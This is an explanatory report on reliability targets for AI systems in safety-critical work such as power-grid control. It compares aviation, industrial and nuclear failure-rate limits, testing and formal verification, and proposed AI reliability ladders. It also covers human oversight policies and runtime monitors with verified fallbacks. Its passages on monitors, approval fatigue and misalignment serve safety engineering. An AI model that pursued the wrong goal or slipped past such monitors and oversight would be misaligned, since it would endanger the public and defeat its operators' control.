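# Reliability targets for AI systems in safety-critical tasks, and whether formal verification can reach them

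## What does "one failure in a billion hours" mean, and where does the figure come from?

A reliability target is a limit on how often a system may fail. Engineers work to such limits in aircraft controls, reactor shutdown systems and other equipment whose failure can kill people, and some researchers now want similar limits for artificial intelligence (AI). The best-known target, from civil aviation, is one failure in a billion flight hours, written 10⁻⁹ per hour. This figure is a limit, not the rate at which airliners crash or a measured property of their software.

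In this report, a delegated task is one that an AI system carries out without a person checking each action first. For example, an AI system might control part of a power grid, opening and closing circuit breakers and ordering power stations to produce more or less. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (US National Academies, 2025) lists power grid control among safety-critical systems, those whose malfunction can harm their users, the public or the environment. A bad enough mistake could black out a city, including its hospitals and water pumps. A reliability target states how rarely the system may make such a mistake.

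### Failures per what?

A failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure, such as an hour, a use, a task, a mile or a year. People in the field often express success rates in "nines", where 99.9% is three nines, or one failure in a thousand. This shorthand omits the unit, which can be misleading. If the grid controller issues one command a minute and gets 99.99% of them right, it has four nines per command but still issues about 53 wrong commands a year, or 6 × 10⁻³ per hour. To reach 10⁻⁹ per hour, it would need nearly eleven nines per command.

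An hourly failure rate is awkward for equipment that rarely acts. The same grid may have an emergency function that cuts off some customers to save the rest when the network is about to collapse. This function may sit idle for years, so the relevant measure is the chance that it fails when needed, which engineers call the probability of failure on demand.

A rate also holds only for certain situations. Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the HSE, defines safety integrity as the probability that a system performs its safety function "under all stated conditions within a stated period of time". The stated range of situations is the system's operating conditions, and for a system that has learned its behaviour from data it matters in a very direct way. As Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, points out, a trained network that has stopped learning is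 deterministic: the same input always gets the same response, right or wrong. Chance comes in only through the inputs. Pai therefore defines the probability of failure as the combined probability of all the inputs that the network gets wrong:

P(failure) = Σ w(x) · P(x)

Here x ranges over the possible inputs, P(x) is the frequency of x in use, and w(x) is 1 if the response is wrong and 0 if it is right. A grid controller might err whenever ice brings down two lines at once. If that happens in one hour out of 100,000 in a mild region and one hour out of 1,000 in a cold one, the same program has a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour in the mild region and 10⁻³ per hour in the cold one.

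### The aviation figure

Aviation regulators first grade each failure condition, a defined way in which an aircraft function can fail, by its worst effect. Losing every cockpit display while the aircraft is in cloud would be one such condition. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then links each grade to a permitted probability in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for makers of large aircraft.

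| Severity | Worst effect | How often the condition may occur, in words | Upper limit, average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Not expected in the whole life of all aircraft of the type | 10⁻⁹ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | A few times in the life of all aircraft of the type | 10⁻⁷ |
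| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | Several times in the combined life of a number of aircraft | 10⁻⁵ |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, some discomfort | Once or more in the life of each aircraft | 10⁻³ |

The limits are approximate. The FAA puts "on the order of" before each one because data on component failures are seldom precise, and in the two strictest rows it accepts a calculated value up to three times the limit. It does not require a calculation for minor conditions.

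The numbers go back to Concorde. In the 1960s, by the FAA's account, the British aviation authority put the probability of a severe accident at about one per million flight hours, and estimated that a tenth of such accidents came from the design of the aircraft's systems. It reasoned that a new aircraft should do no worse. That gave a limit for all system causes together:

10⁻⁶ severe accidents per flight hour × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour

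A manufacturer can hardly use this limit directly, since nobody can tell whether an aircraft meets it until someone has analysed every system on board and added up the results. The authority therefore assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 failure conditions that could be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁷ per flight hour ÷ 100 failure conditions = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each

The team that designs the brakes can then work to its own figure without waiting for the team that designs the hydraulics. Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities wrote in an earlier text, *System Design and Analysis*, that they had assumed the number of catastrophic conditions, 100, "arbitrarily". If they had assumed ten, the figure would be 10⁻⁸ instead of 10⁻⁹. The starting accident rate is not firm either. An article in the trade magazine Vertical begins from about four accidents per million hours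 in the 1970s, takes a tenth of that, and reaches 10⁻⁷ only by asking for an improvement. The target therefore makes new aircraft about four times safer on the magazine's account, but only holds them to the existing record on the British account. The FAA has kept the values because aircraft designed to them, and to the accompanying qualitative rules, have proved acceptably safe in service.

So 10⁻⁹ is a single failure condition's share of a budget. The FAA defines the average probability per flight hour as the number of times the condition is expected to occur over the life of all aircraft of a type, divided by their total flight hours. An imaginary type with 1,000 aircraft, each flying 50,000 hours, would fly 50 million hours in total. A condition exactly at the limit would occur 0.05 times on average, so it would probably never happen. If all 100 conditions were at the limit, the fleet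 would have five catastrophes on average.

Actual accident figures differ again because they include every cause. The National Academies cite a fatality risk for commercial jets in 2022 of 0.11 per million sectors, a sector being one flight from take-off to landing. A person who took one flight a day would expect a fatal accident after about 25,000 years. That is an excellent record, but it is still about 10⁻⁷ per flight. Assuming an average flight of two hours, the rate is about 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, roughly fifty times the 10⁻⁹ that people sometimes quote as aviation's safety record. The FAA itself warns that its values are not accident-rate goals or expectations.

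Meeting the number is also not sufficient by itself. With very narrow exceptions, the US rules don't allow any single failure to lead to a catastrophe, so a designer cannot rely on one component with a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁰. The FAA also does not accept a calculated probability below 10⁻⁹ as sufficient if experience suggests that the condition can occur.

The figure does not apply directly to software. The JAA text excludes software from these methods because it is not feasible to assess the number or kind of errors that remain in a program after design and testing. Regulators instead set rules for how software is developed, with more rigour where the consequences of failure are worse. According to Pai, the prevailing guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities for software, and engineers allocate and check numerical targets only for hardware. An airliner whose flight controls depend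 on software therefore meets a target of 10⁻⁹ only in the sense that the calculated failure probability of its hardware is low enough and the developers have followed the process required for software whose failure could be catastrophic.

Pai expects that learned components will have to meet numerical targets too, and gives an example. A neural network watches a camera on a taxiing aircraft for "no entry" signs and warns the crew when it sees one. The pilots are looking out for the signs anyway, so an earlier safety assessment grades the loss of the warning as minor, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. A fault tree (a diagram that traces a failure back to its possible causes) then allots 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to signs that the network misses, and Pai halves this, assuming that an average four-hour flight passes two signs. In an aircraft without pilots, a failure of the same network would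 presumably be graded as more serious, with a far stricter limit.

### Industrial and nuclear targets

Outside aviation, the most widely used scale comes from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose standard IEC 61508 covers safety functions performed by electrical and electronic equipment. The standard separates what a safety function must do from how reliably it must do it. The IEC's guide to the standard (2004) gives the example of a rotating blade under a hinged cover. The safety function is to cut power to the motor and brake the blade to a stop within one second when someone lifts the cover by 5 mm or more. The required reliability is given as a safety integrity level (SIL), one of four bands of permitted failure rate, of which SIL 4 is the strictest. In this example, the safety function must meet SIL 2.

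Each level has two definitions, one for equipment that rarely has to act and one for equipment that acts often or all the time. The IEC (2003) uses the same bands in IEC 61511, its version of the standard for process plants such as refineries:

| Level | Rare use: probability of failure on demand | Frequent or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
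| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

"Rare" means no more than once a year, so if a cleaner lifts the blade cover every morning, the cover's interlock belongs in the hourly column. The AI grid controller would also belong there, but its emergency function would fall in the other column. Engineers may not assume that an ordinary control system, built without regard to the standard, has fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. The HSE gives 10⁻⁹ per hour as the lowest rate anyone may claim for a continuously operating system.

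Most of the ten-thousand-fold difference between the table's two SIL 4 limits comes from their units, although *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016), a paper on protecting large machines, describes the hourly figures as more demanding by that factor. A year has roughly 10⁴ hours. If a protection system is needed once a year and fails one time in 10,000, it will fail about once in 10,000 years, or once in 10⁸ hours. That rate, 10⁻⁸ per hour, is the upper limit of SIL 4 for equipment that works continuously.

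The conversion depends on how often the function is called on. The manufacturer Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* reproduces an IEC explanation in which the probability of failure on demand equals the rate of hazardous events divided by the rate of demands. Suppose the grid's emergency function fails once in 1,000 calls. A robust grid that needs it every five years will collapse once in 5,000 years, while a grid that needs it every year will collapse once in 1,000 years.

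Even for one piece of hardware, converting between a failure rate per hour and a probability of failure on demand requires further facts, as *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) notes. Suppose a relay develops hidden faults at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour. If technicians test it once a year, they find a fault half a year after it arises on average, so the relay is out of order about 0.4% of the time. Its probability of failure on demand is then about 4 × 10⁻³, which is within SIL 2. If they test it monthly, the probability drops below 4 × 10⁻⁴ and the relay reaches SIL 3, although its fault rate is unchanged.

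The usual target for nuclear plants is that damage to the reactor core should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, according to *Nuclear & Aerospace PRA*, an online review of how the two industries divide up their safety targets. The review puts the level that plants achieve at about one in 100,000. Divided by the 8,760 hours in a year, the target is about 10⁻⁸ per hour. This covers all the ways in which the core can be damaged, so it should be compared with aviation's total of 10⁻⁷ for all catastrophic system failures, which is about ten times less strict, rather than with aviation's 10⁻⁹, which is about ten times stricter. Core damage also need not release radiation (the review gives a separate target of 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year for a large early release), whereas a catastrophic failure condition in an aircraft kills people by definition. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical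 Challenges with Dataset Construction*, report a British limit based on deaths, under which a reactor accident that could kill more than 100 people should have a probability below 10⁻⁷ per year.

AI systems add other units, such as errors per image. The leading image classifiers that Goldman and Tsotsos discuss scored about 99% on a standard test, or about one error per hundred images. The test counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the program's five best guesses. The same paper gives a limit for road vehicles of 10⁻⁸ failures per driving hour. These two rates cannot be compared directly. A camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 36,000 an hour, so if every wrong label counted as a failure of the car, the classifier could make only about three errors in 10¹³ images to stay within the limit. Most wrong labels do no harm, and other parts of the car may catch those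 that would, but the accuracy score does not measure how many do harm.

### Testing and formal verification

Once a target is set, someone has to show that the system meets it, either by testing the system or by proving something about it. A small routine in the grid controller can serve as an example. It sorts a list of power lines by load, heaviest first, so that the controller can select which line to relieve.

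Testing means running the routine on a sample of inputs and checking the results. A tester might generate a thousand lists and find that the routine sorts all of them correctly. If the lists are a random sample of those the routine will be given in use, the tester can be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than three lists in a thousand. But there are about 10⁹⁶ possible lists of just ten 32-bit numbers. A routine that fails only on lists that have more than 5,000 entries and contain two equal ones will probably pass the test. Engineers can sometimes test simple equipment exhaustively. For complex systems, the FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the states the system can be in, or impractical, because there are too many tests to run. Supporting a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour by sampling would take billions of hours of testing.

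Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program satisfies a stated property for every input the proof covers. Suppose the sorting routine starts with an empty list, which is trivially in order, and inserts one entry at a time. If the list is in order and the routine places the next entry directly behind the last one that is at least as large, the list stays in order. By induction, the list is in order after every insertion, whatever its length and whatever numbers it contains. A separate program, the proof checker, can confirm each step. The proof covers the long list with two equal entries, so that list needs no separate test.

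The stated property is called the specification, and it says precisely what a system must or must not do. It is harder to get right than it looks. For a sorting program, requiring only that the output be in order is not enough, because a program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement. The specification must also require that the output contain exactly the entries of the input, each as many times as it occurred there. The IEC lists incorrect specifications, and omissions from them, first among its causes of dangerous failures. A proof does not protect against either, because it shows only that the program meets the specification as written.

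The proof also covers only the numbers in the list, not the state of the power lines. Proving that the most heavily loaded line comes first requires assumptions about how large the meters' errors can be, how old a reading can get, and whether each meter is on the line it is supposed to measure. Such a mathematical description of the system's surroundings is called a world model. If a meter is stuck at yesterday's value and the world model doesn't allow for that, the routine will still sort the list correctly, but the controller will relieve the wrong line.

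A proof's trusted base is everything it relies on but does not prove. For the sorting routine, this includes the proof checker, the compiler that translates the program into machine instructions, the processor that executes them, and any unproved assumptions, such as those about the meters. An error in any of these can make the routine fail in practice despite the proof. A faulty compiler may turn a correct program into incorrect instructions, and a failing memory chip may scramble the list after the routine has sorted it.

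## What reliability targets have been proposed for AI systems, and what does each assume?

Most proposals for AI borrow reliability figures from aviation, industry and nuclear power, and arrange them in stages. They allow a system to fail fairly often when little is at stake and a person is watching, but require lower failure rates as the stakes rise and human supervision decreases. The proposals disagree about whether to count all of the AI system's failures or only those that the people around it don't catch, and about whether to compare the system with a machine or with a human.

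### The Delegation Risk ladder

The Delegation Risk Framework's *Cross-Domain Benchmarks* sets out four successive stages, each with a failure rate taken from other industries and a description of two or three lines. The framework's website is undated but cites research from 2025. Its main author is Ozzie Gooen, who had substantial help from the AI model Claude. Gooen leads the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, a forecasting nonprofit, according to the Foresight Institute's *Ozzie Gooen*. The power-grid examples below are only illustrations.

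At a failure rate of about 10⁻², which Gooen likens to general software, an AI system suits low-stakes work with a person in the loop, given extensive monitoring and a fallback. It might draft a weekly maintenance plan for the grid, which an engineer reads before any crew sets out. A bad draft means an hour of rewriting. Because the engineer checks everything first, the task is not yet delegated. Supporting the figure would take only modest evidence, such as about 300 trial plans without a serious mistake.

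Financial grade, 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴, suits moderate stakes, provided that something verifies the output and engineers use formal methods on the critical paths. For example, an AI system could trade reserve power while a separate program, formally proved correct, blocks any order above a limit. Staff would notice a bad trade only afterwards, but money can usually compensate for the harm. This grade assumes that the AI system has a test record and that the program checking it has a proof.

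Gooen's target for autonomous systems in safety-critical roles is medical-device grade, or 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ failures per use, and he thinks reaching it may take fundamental advances. The controller that opens and closes circuit breakers falls into this category because its operators can take over, but perhaps only after a wrong command has cut the power, and nobody can undo the harm the outage has already caused in a hospital. Gooen does not specify what evidence would show that a system meets the target. Supporting a rate of 10⁻⁶ by testing alone would take about three million uses without a failure.

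The top stage, aviation and nuclear grade (about 10⁻⁹), would suit a system whose failure could black out a whole country before anyone could step in. Gooen is unsure whether current approaches can reach it and suggests that it may require formally verifying the AI system itself. But in the Delegation Risk Framework's *Formal Verification Limits for AI Systems*, Gooen judges complete verification of models with billions of parameters infeasible at present. Work at this level has begun with much narrower systems. The FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) covers a single aircraft function at Level A, the level for software whose failure could be catastrophic.

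### How well the ladder holds up

Gooen's site took a few days to write, and its numbers are "illustrative, not validated", according to the Delegation Risk Framework's *About This Site*. The framework's *Estimates Registry* presents its estimates as hypotheses to test, and the *Introduction* describes the application to AI as largely untested at scale. The problems still matter because anyone who sets a series of AI reliability targets using other industries' figures will face them.

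The worst problem is that the four stages have no units, while the industry figures they are based on use units that change from row to row. The table applies those units to a grid controller that issues one command a minute, counting each command as one operation and one use.

| Grade | Rate, with the unit of the source industry | Failures the controller may have |
|---|---|---|
| General software | 10⁻² per operation | About 5,300 a year |
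| Financial | 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ per day | One in 3 to 27 years |
| Medical device | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ per use | Five a year to one in two years |
| Aviation and nuclear | 10⁻⁹ per hour | One in about 114,000 years |

For this controller, medical-device grade allows about fourteen times as many failures as financial grade, although it is meant to be the stricter stage. The stages would be in the intended order for a system that acted once a day.

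The failure rates given for present AI are estimates not based on measurements. Gooen estimates one failure in ten operations for general software, which would miss even the first stage. The estimates are 10⁻⁴ per hour for aviation and 10⁻² per year, or about 10⁻⁶ per hour, for nuclear power. The estimates are better for stricter industries, but the nuclear figure means one failure in a hundred years, and no AI system has run for that long. The nuclear target also varies across the site. The benchmarks page gives 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year in one table and 10⁻⁵ in another, while the overview of the Delegation Risk Framework gives 10⁻⁶.

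Gooen also puts the gap between AI and aviation at 1,000 times in one place and 100,000 times in another. The larger figure comes from a worked example. Airliners have about 10⁻⁷ fatal accidents per flight hour, and an AI system spends about 30 seconds on a task. To match the airliners, it may fail at a rate of

10⁻⁷ per hour × 30/3,600 hours ≈ 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per task

Gooen rounds this to 10⁻⁹ and sets it against an assumed 10⁻⁴ critical failures per task. If the comparison is with aviation's design limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour instead, the system may fail only about 8 × 10⁻¹² times per task. The answer therefore depends on which aviation figure one uses, and on whether 10⁻⁴ is the AI system's failure rate per hour or per task:

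| Assumed AI failure rate | Gap to the accident rate, 10⁻⁷ per hour | Gap to the design limit, 10⁻⁹ per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ per hour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times |
| 10⁻⁴ per 30-second task | 120,000 times | 12 million times |

The left-hand column is the fairer comparison for all of an AI system's critical failures combined, because 10⁻⁹ is the share allotted to a single failure condition. Even that comparison holds only if a "critical failure" is as bad as a fatal accident, and for most 30-second tasks it is not.

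The ladder leaves out severity, although the framework has a place for it. Gooen defines delegation risk as an expected cost, the sum of each possible harm's probability multiplied by its damage. In one example, an AI system that installs new software has a 5% chance of installing faulty code, at a cost of $20,000, and a 0.01% chance of installing malicious code, at a cost of $1 million. The faulty code contributes $1,000 to the risk and the malicious code $100, so the milder but more common failure matters more. (The example then adds a checking program that stops 99% of the malicious code, and gives the total risk as falling from $1,770 to $671. The new total should be $1,671, because stopping the malicious code saves only $99. The lower figure omits the faulty code.) Expected costs account for severity when comparing tasks, which failure rates alone do not, but they treat a thousand small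 losses as equal to one disaster of the same total cost, which few people would accept for a power grid.

### Setting the target by severity and control

An older scheme, in Lohn's *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020), deals with severity better. Lohn compared the safety levels of several industries by approximate failure rate and asked where the AI of the day would fall. Even on the lenient five-guess score described in Section 1, the best image classifiers got more than one picture in a hundred wrong, which Lohn matched to SIL 1 for rarely used equipment. In continuous use, they could have classified less than one picture every ten hours and still met even aviation's loosest limit, 10⁻³ failures per hour. Lohn concluded that AI's reliability was a more immediate problem than how to test it.

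Those classifiers are outdated, but Lohn's account of how car makers choose a safety level is still useful. Under the industry's standard, ISO 26262, engineers grade each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the situation arises, and how easily the driver could keep control. Together, these grades give a level from A to D, or none at all. If a fault could kill someone in a situation that drivers meet all the time, the level is B when the driver can easily correct it and D when correcting it is difficult or impossible. In Lohn's approximate conversion, B means 10⁻⁷ failures per hour and D means 10⁻⁸, so removing the driver tightens the target tenfold for the same fault. Restricting the car to dry, sunny places loosens it, because some dangerous situations become rarer.

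This gives a reason for each step in strictness, where the Delegation Risk ladder has only hints such as "human-in-loop". But the method assumes that engineers can list the hazards one at a time and judge how often each will arise. They can do that for a car's brakes, but it is much harder for a general-purpose AI agent, which may do tasks as different as writing software and ordering supplies. Lohn also concedes that treating the levels simply as tolerable failure rates is unfair to the standards, since they prescribe working methods too.

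### Nines per step

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who used to lead work on driver assistance at Tesla, speaks of a "march of nines". *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) turns the idea into a model in which each additional nine of reliability, from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, takes about the same amount of engineering work. Small failure rates add up over a long task. If a task has E steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and one failure spoils the whole task, then the task succeeds with probability pᴱ. For example, if restoring power to a district takes 100 switching operations and each has a 99% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is 36.6%.

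A person can limit the damage by checking the work at intervals. If each stretch between checks must succeed with probability R, its greatest length is

k = log R / log p, rounded down

This formula turns the march of nines into a set of targets, where each tier sets how long a system may work unsupervised. The middle column below uses R = 80%, the value in Liang's simulations.

| Success rate per step | Steps between checks | Chance of completing 100 steps unchecked |
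|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 22 | 36.6% |
| 99.9% | 223 | 90.5% |
| 99.99% | 2,231 | 99.0% |

Liang concludes that people will always have to do an amount of checking proportional to the length of the task, which is right for any fixed p. Liang also argues that better agents reduce the checking only slowly, but the formula suggests otherwise. Each additional nine of reliability makes the permitted stretch about ten times as long, so if every nine takes the same effort to add, the checking falls about tenfold each time that effort is made.

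An 80% chance of success is enough for a draft report that someone can fix, but dangerous tasks require a higher chance, so each tier allows fewer steps between checks. If each stretch between checks must succeed 99.99% of the time, an agent with four nines per step needs a check after every step, and an agent restoring the district's power unchecked needs six nines per step. The model also assumes that steps fail independently and that the agent cannot notice and repair its own mistakes. An agent that checks the state of each breaker before moving on would do better than the table's figures. An agent that misreads the network diagram at the start may do much worse than expected from its average reliability per step, because the same misreading can spoil many steps.

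Liang offers no measurements to support the claim that each nine takes equal effort. Taken literally, the claim would mean that reaching nine nines takes only four and a half times as much effort as reaching two. It also covers only the effort of reaching a given reliability. Showing that a system has reached it takes ten times as many trials for each additional nine.

### Targets for people and AI together

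An organisation that uses an AI agent may care less about the agent's own failure rate than about how many errors remain after its staff have done their part. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, set the target there. Their procedure, from the company Scale AI, starts with a required reliability Y. An oversight policy, π, determines when a person steps in, for example by reviewing some of the agent's finished cases. R(π) is the share of cases that end correctly under that policy and C(π) is the average cost per case, including staff time. The procedure looks for the cheapest policy that is good enough:

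minimise C(π), subject to R(π) ≥ Y

The evaluators then freeze the chosen policy and test it on cases they did not use to choose it. If no policy reaches Y, they do not qualify the agent for that target.

In one trial, 16 AI systems audited 750 cases from patient records. One question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To meet a target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. How much human review is needed depends on whether an organisation can pick out the cases a system is likely to get wrong, which accuracy alone does not measure.

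A target of 76% allows 24 failures in 100 cases, far more than the first stage of the Delegation Risk ladder. Chatrath and colleagues' procedure can be used with a stricter target, but even if all 750 cases had been used for the final test and all had succeeded, the lowest failure rate they could have supported is about 0.4%. The procedure assumes that the test cases are typical of future work and that someone knows the right answers. It is simplest when a person can review the result before anyone acts on it, so it suits an audit of old records better than a circuit breaker. If people intervene partway through a task, the agent may act differently afterwards, so evaluators need a new run or simulation for every policy. R(π) counts all failures equally, but users can add a separate limit on severe losses.

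Oversight can also loosen over time. Under graduated autonomy, a person at first approves every important action, and the operator drops some of these approvals as the agent builds up a good record, much as many organisations do with new employees. But the record can make the agent look more reliable than it is, because people who face a stream of approval requests tend to start approving them without checking, and errors that nobody notices don't appear in the record. The record also covers only the conditions in which the agent earned it. A good record of switching suburban power lines all summer supports less supervision of that work in summer, but it is weak evidence that the agent can take over the main transmission lines in an ice storm. Yet operators often give an agent more autonomy so that they can move it on to new work.

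*Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1* (McGregor, Nathani and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades agents separately for each task. Its levels are ordered by the kind of failure that an agent has shown it can avoid. An agent at R0 is supported only by research results. At R1 it can do the task in ordinary circumstances, and at R2 it also keeps to that task. R3 has three parts, which testers can assess in parallel: protecting confidential data, staying under the user's control, and coping with unusual circumstances. R4 adds resistance to attack, and R5 adds predictable and consistent behaviour, including the ability to explain actions.

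An organisation could use some of these levels to decide what to allow an agent to do. It could give the agent access to private data once it had passed the confidentiality tests, and use it where more is at stake once it had passed the user control tests. The user control tests require the agent to obtain explicit consent before any irreversible or high-consequence action, so it may not take the actions that most need a strict reliability target alone. The order of the levels reflects the cost of testing, and MLCommons plans to develop the tests for each level only when agents have reached the previous one. That is sensible for the tasks it looked at first, such as airline booking and managing a vending machine. But for a power grid, a controller that works well on ordinary days but yields to an attacker is worse than none, so an operator would have to wait for R4 before connecting any agent.

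### Better than the person, or better than any machine before?

Many people would accept a simpler target, which is that the AI system should fail less often than the person it replaces. How strict that is depends on the job. By Gooen's figures, doctors get 10–15% of diagnoses wrong, and hospital staff make errors in 1–2% of the doses they give. Gooen therefore suggests that AI dosing recommendations should be wrong less than 0.5% of the time. An error rate of 0.4% would be well below the staff's, but still 400 times the highest rate allowed for medical-device grade.

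Human performance in other jobs sets a very high standard. The 2022 essay *Humans are very reliable agents* starts from about one death per 100 million miles driven in the United States. Assuming a driver makes 100 decisions a mile, about one decision in ten billion is fatal. Commercial aviation had about 40 million flights a year before the pandemic and only a handful of fatal crashes, so if a pilot has 100 chances per flight to make a fatal mistake, pilots fail about once in a billion chances. Cosmetic surgery has one death per 300,000 operations, or one per 60 million chances if the surgeon has 200 chances to kill the patient in each operation. The essay compares these figures with a language model that avoided a particular kind of bad output 99.997% of the time, which was then a very good result.

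The essay gives only rough figures, and the weakest input is the number of decisions. Readers objected that drivers make few life-or-death decisions, because they can correct most mistakes with the next movement of the wheel. With one such decision a mile instead of 100, the driver's record drops from one failure in ten billion to one in 100 million. An hourly rate doesn't depend on the number of decisions. At an average of 30 miles an hour, one death per 100 million miles is 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is 300 times the aviation limit for a single catastrophic failure condition. Drivers therefore look far less reliable than aircraft systems when failures are counted per hour, even though they look as reliable when failures are counted per decision.

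Other objections concern what the human safety record measures. Road and vehicle engineers have spent a century making mistakes less deadly, and surgery was once much more dangerous, though humans performed it then too. One reader commented that jobs have evolved around the mistakes people make. A machine that makes fewer mistakes of a different kind might therefore do more harm in the same job. It is also unclear whether to count deliberate harm, such as a pilot crashing an aircraft on purpose. A reply below the essay excludes this as more like misalignment, where an AI system pursues the wrong goal, than like error. A reliability target for a delegated task can't exclude it so easily, because passengers die whether the crash is deliberate or accidental.

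Comparing a system with people has the advantage of accounting for the harm caused by delaying deployment. A driving system that killed one person per 200 million miles would, at 30 miles an hour, cause 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, or 150 times the 10⁻⁹ limit. Human drivers would kill two people over the same distance, so a regulator who insisted on 10⁻⁹ would allow one more death per 200 million miles than if the system replaced them.

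The argument for requiring AI systems to be more reliable than any earlier technology rests on how many copies could run at once and how much people would depend on them. The hypothetical aircraft type in Section 1 flew 50 million hours in total. Ten million copies of an AI system running simultaneously would accumulate that many hours in five hours. At 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour, they would have one about every four days. Many copies might also fail together. Lohn points out that the variety among human operators gives some protection against the whole fleet failing at once. Identical copies of a program that misread an ice storm would make the same mistake in every control room, whereas a tired dispatcher makes it in only one. By then, there may be no dispatchers left who remember how to run the grid by hand.

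These arguments support different targets for different tasks. For tasks like driving, where failures happen separately and people have a known record, beating that record on the same roads and in the same weather is a reasonable condition for deployment. The record of individual people is the wrong standard when one fault can cause failures everywhere at once, as in a power grid, because no single dispatcher could have blacked out every city on the same night.

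## How much of a target can backups, monitors and people carry?

A reliability target applies to a whole system, so one component may fail far more often than the target allows if other parts catch its errors. For an AI system that controls part of a power grid, those parts might be a program that blocks dangerous commands, protective relays on the lines and a dispatcher in the control room. How much these parts help depends largely on whether they fail when the AI system does.

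### From the system's target to the component's

Pai's airport example shows how engineers can divide a target. The component that looks for "no entry" signs while an aircraft taxis is allowed to miss a sign in at most one in 5,000 taxi operations (2 × 10⁻⁴). The neural network inside it processes one image at a time, so its requirement has to be set per image.

The network gets twelve images of a sign while there is still time to stop. A simple program counts the images in which the network found the sign, and confirms the sign if there are at least six. The component therefore fails only if the network misses the sign in seven or more images. If the network misses it in each image with probability p, independently of the other images, then

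P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of twelve. The result equals 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin, which brings the chance of failure down to about 5 × 10⁻⁵. A network that misses the sign in one image out of ten is then good enough for a component that may fail only once in 5,000 operations.

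Most of that improvement comes from assuming the misses are independent, and Pai concedes that they are not. Successive images of the same sign are nearly identical, so a network that misses a sign half covered by snow may miss it twelve times in a row. In the extreme case, where all twelve answers always agree, the component overlooks one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit. Pai argues that the calculation only sets the requirements, and that engineers must verify the component on realistic, correlated images. That is reasonable, but it means a measured miss rate of 0.1 per image does not show that the component meets its target, so engineers also have to test it on whole approaches to a sign.

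The method also assumes that the camera works, the data arrive intact and nothing else in view resembles the sign. It leaves out false alarms, and Pai says this omission makes the requirements too optimistic.

### A monitor and a simple fallback

Counting votes from one network does little against a mistake that the network makes every time. Engineers can instead add a simpler backup, as in the Simplex architecture. The main controller performs well but nobody has proved it safe, so a runtime monitor watches the system and hands control to a fallback controller when the system crosses a safety limit. The fallback performs less well but is simple enough to verify formally. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed this arrangement for trying out new controllers on safety-critical equipment, and have since used it with controllers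 that learn.

In a power grid, the main controller could be an AI system that routes power as cheaply as possible. The fallback could be a short program that disconnects customers in a fixed order until every line is within its limit. This gives customers poor service, but engineers can prove that the program reduces the load, and they don't need such a proof for the AI system.

A fallback can help only if the monitor detects danger while there is still time to act. Suppose an overloaded power line can run for ten minutes before it sags into the trees, and the fallback needs two minutes to reduce the load. The monitor then has to hand over within eight minutes. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes one way to decide when to switch, called reachability analysis, in which a program calculates during operation which states the system could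 reach next. The accuracy of this calculation depends on the world model it uses, and it has to finish early enough for the fallback to act.

The fallback must also be able to restore safety from every state in which it might take over. If the AI system has already switched off so many lines that no order of disconnecting customers can save the rest, the fallback is useless. Engineers therefore work out a certified region, the set of states from which the fallback provably recovers, and the monitor must switch to the fallback before the system leaves that region. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that this region limits how freely the main controller can act. If engineers can certify only a small region, the monitor has to interrupt the AI system often, even when the AI system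 would have handled the situation safely. Jäger and colleagues enlarge the region by preparing several fallbacks and choosing between them during operation. In their work on mobile robots, the system stayed safe when they injected faults.

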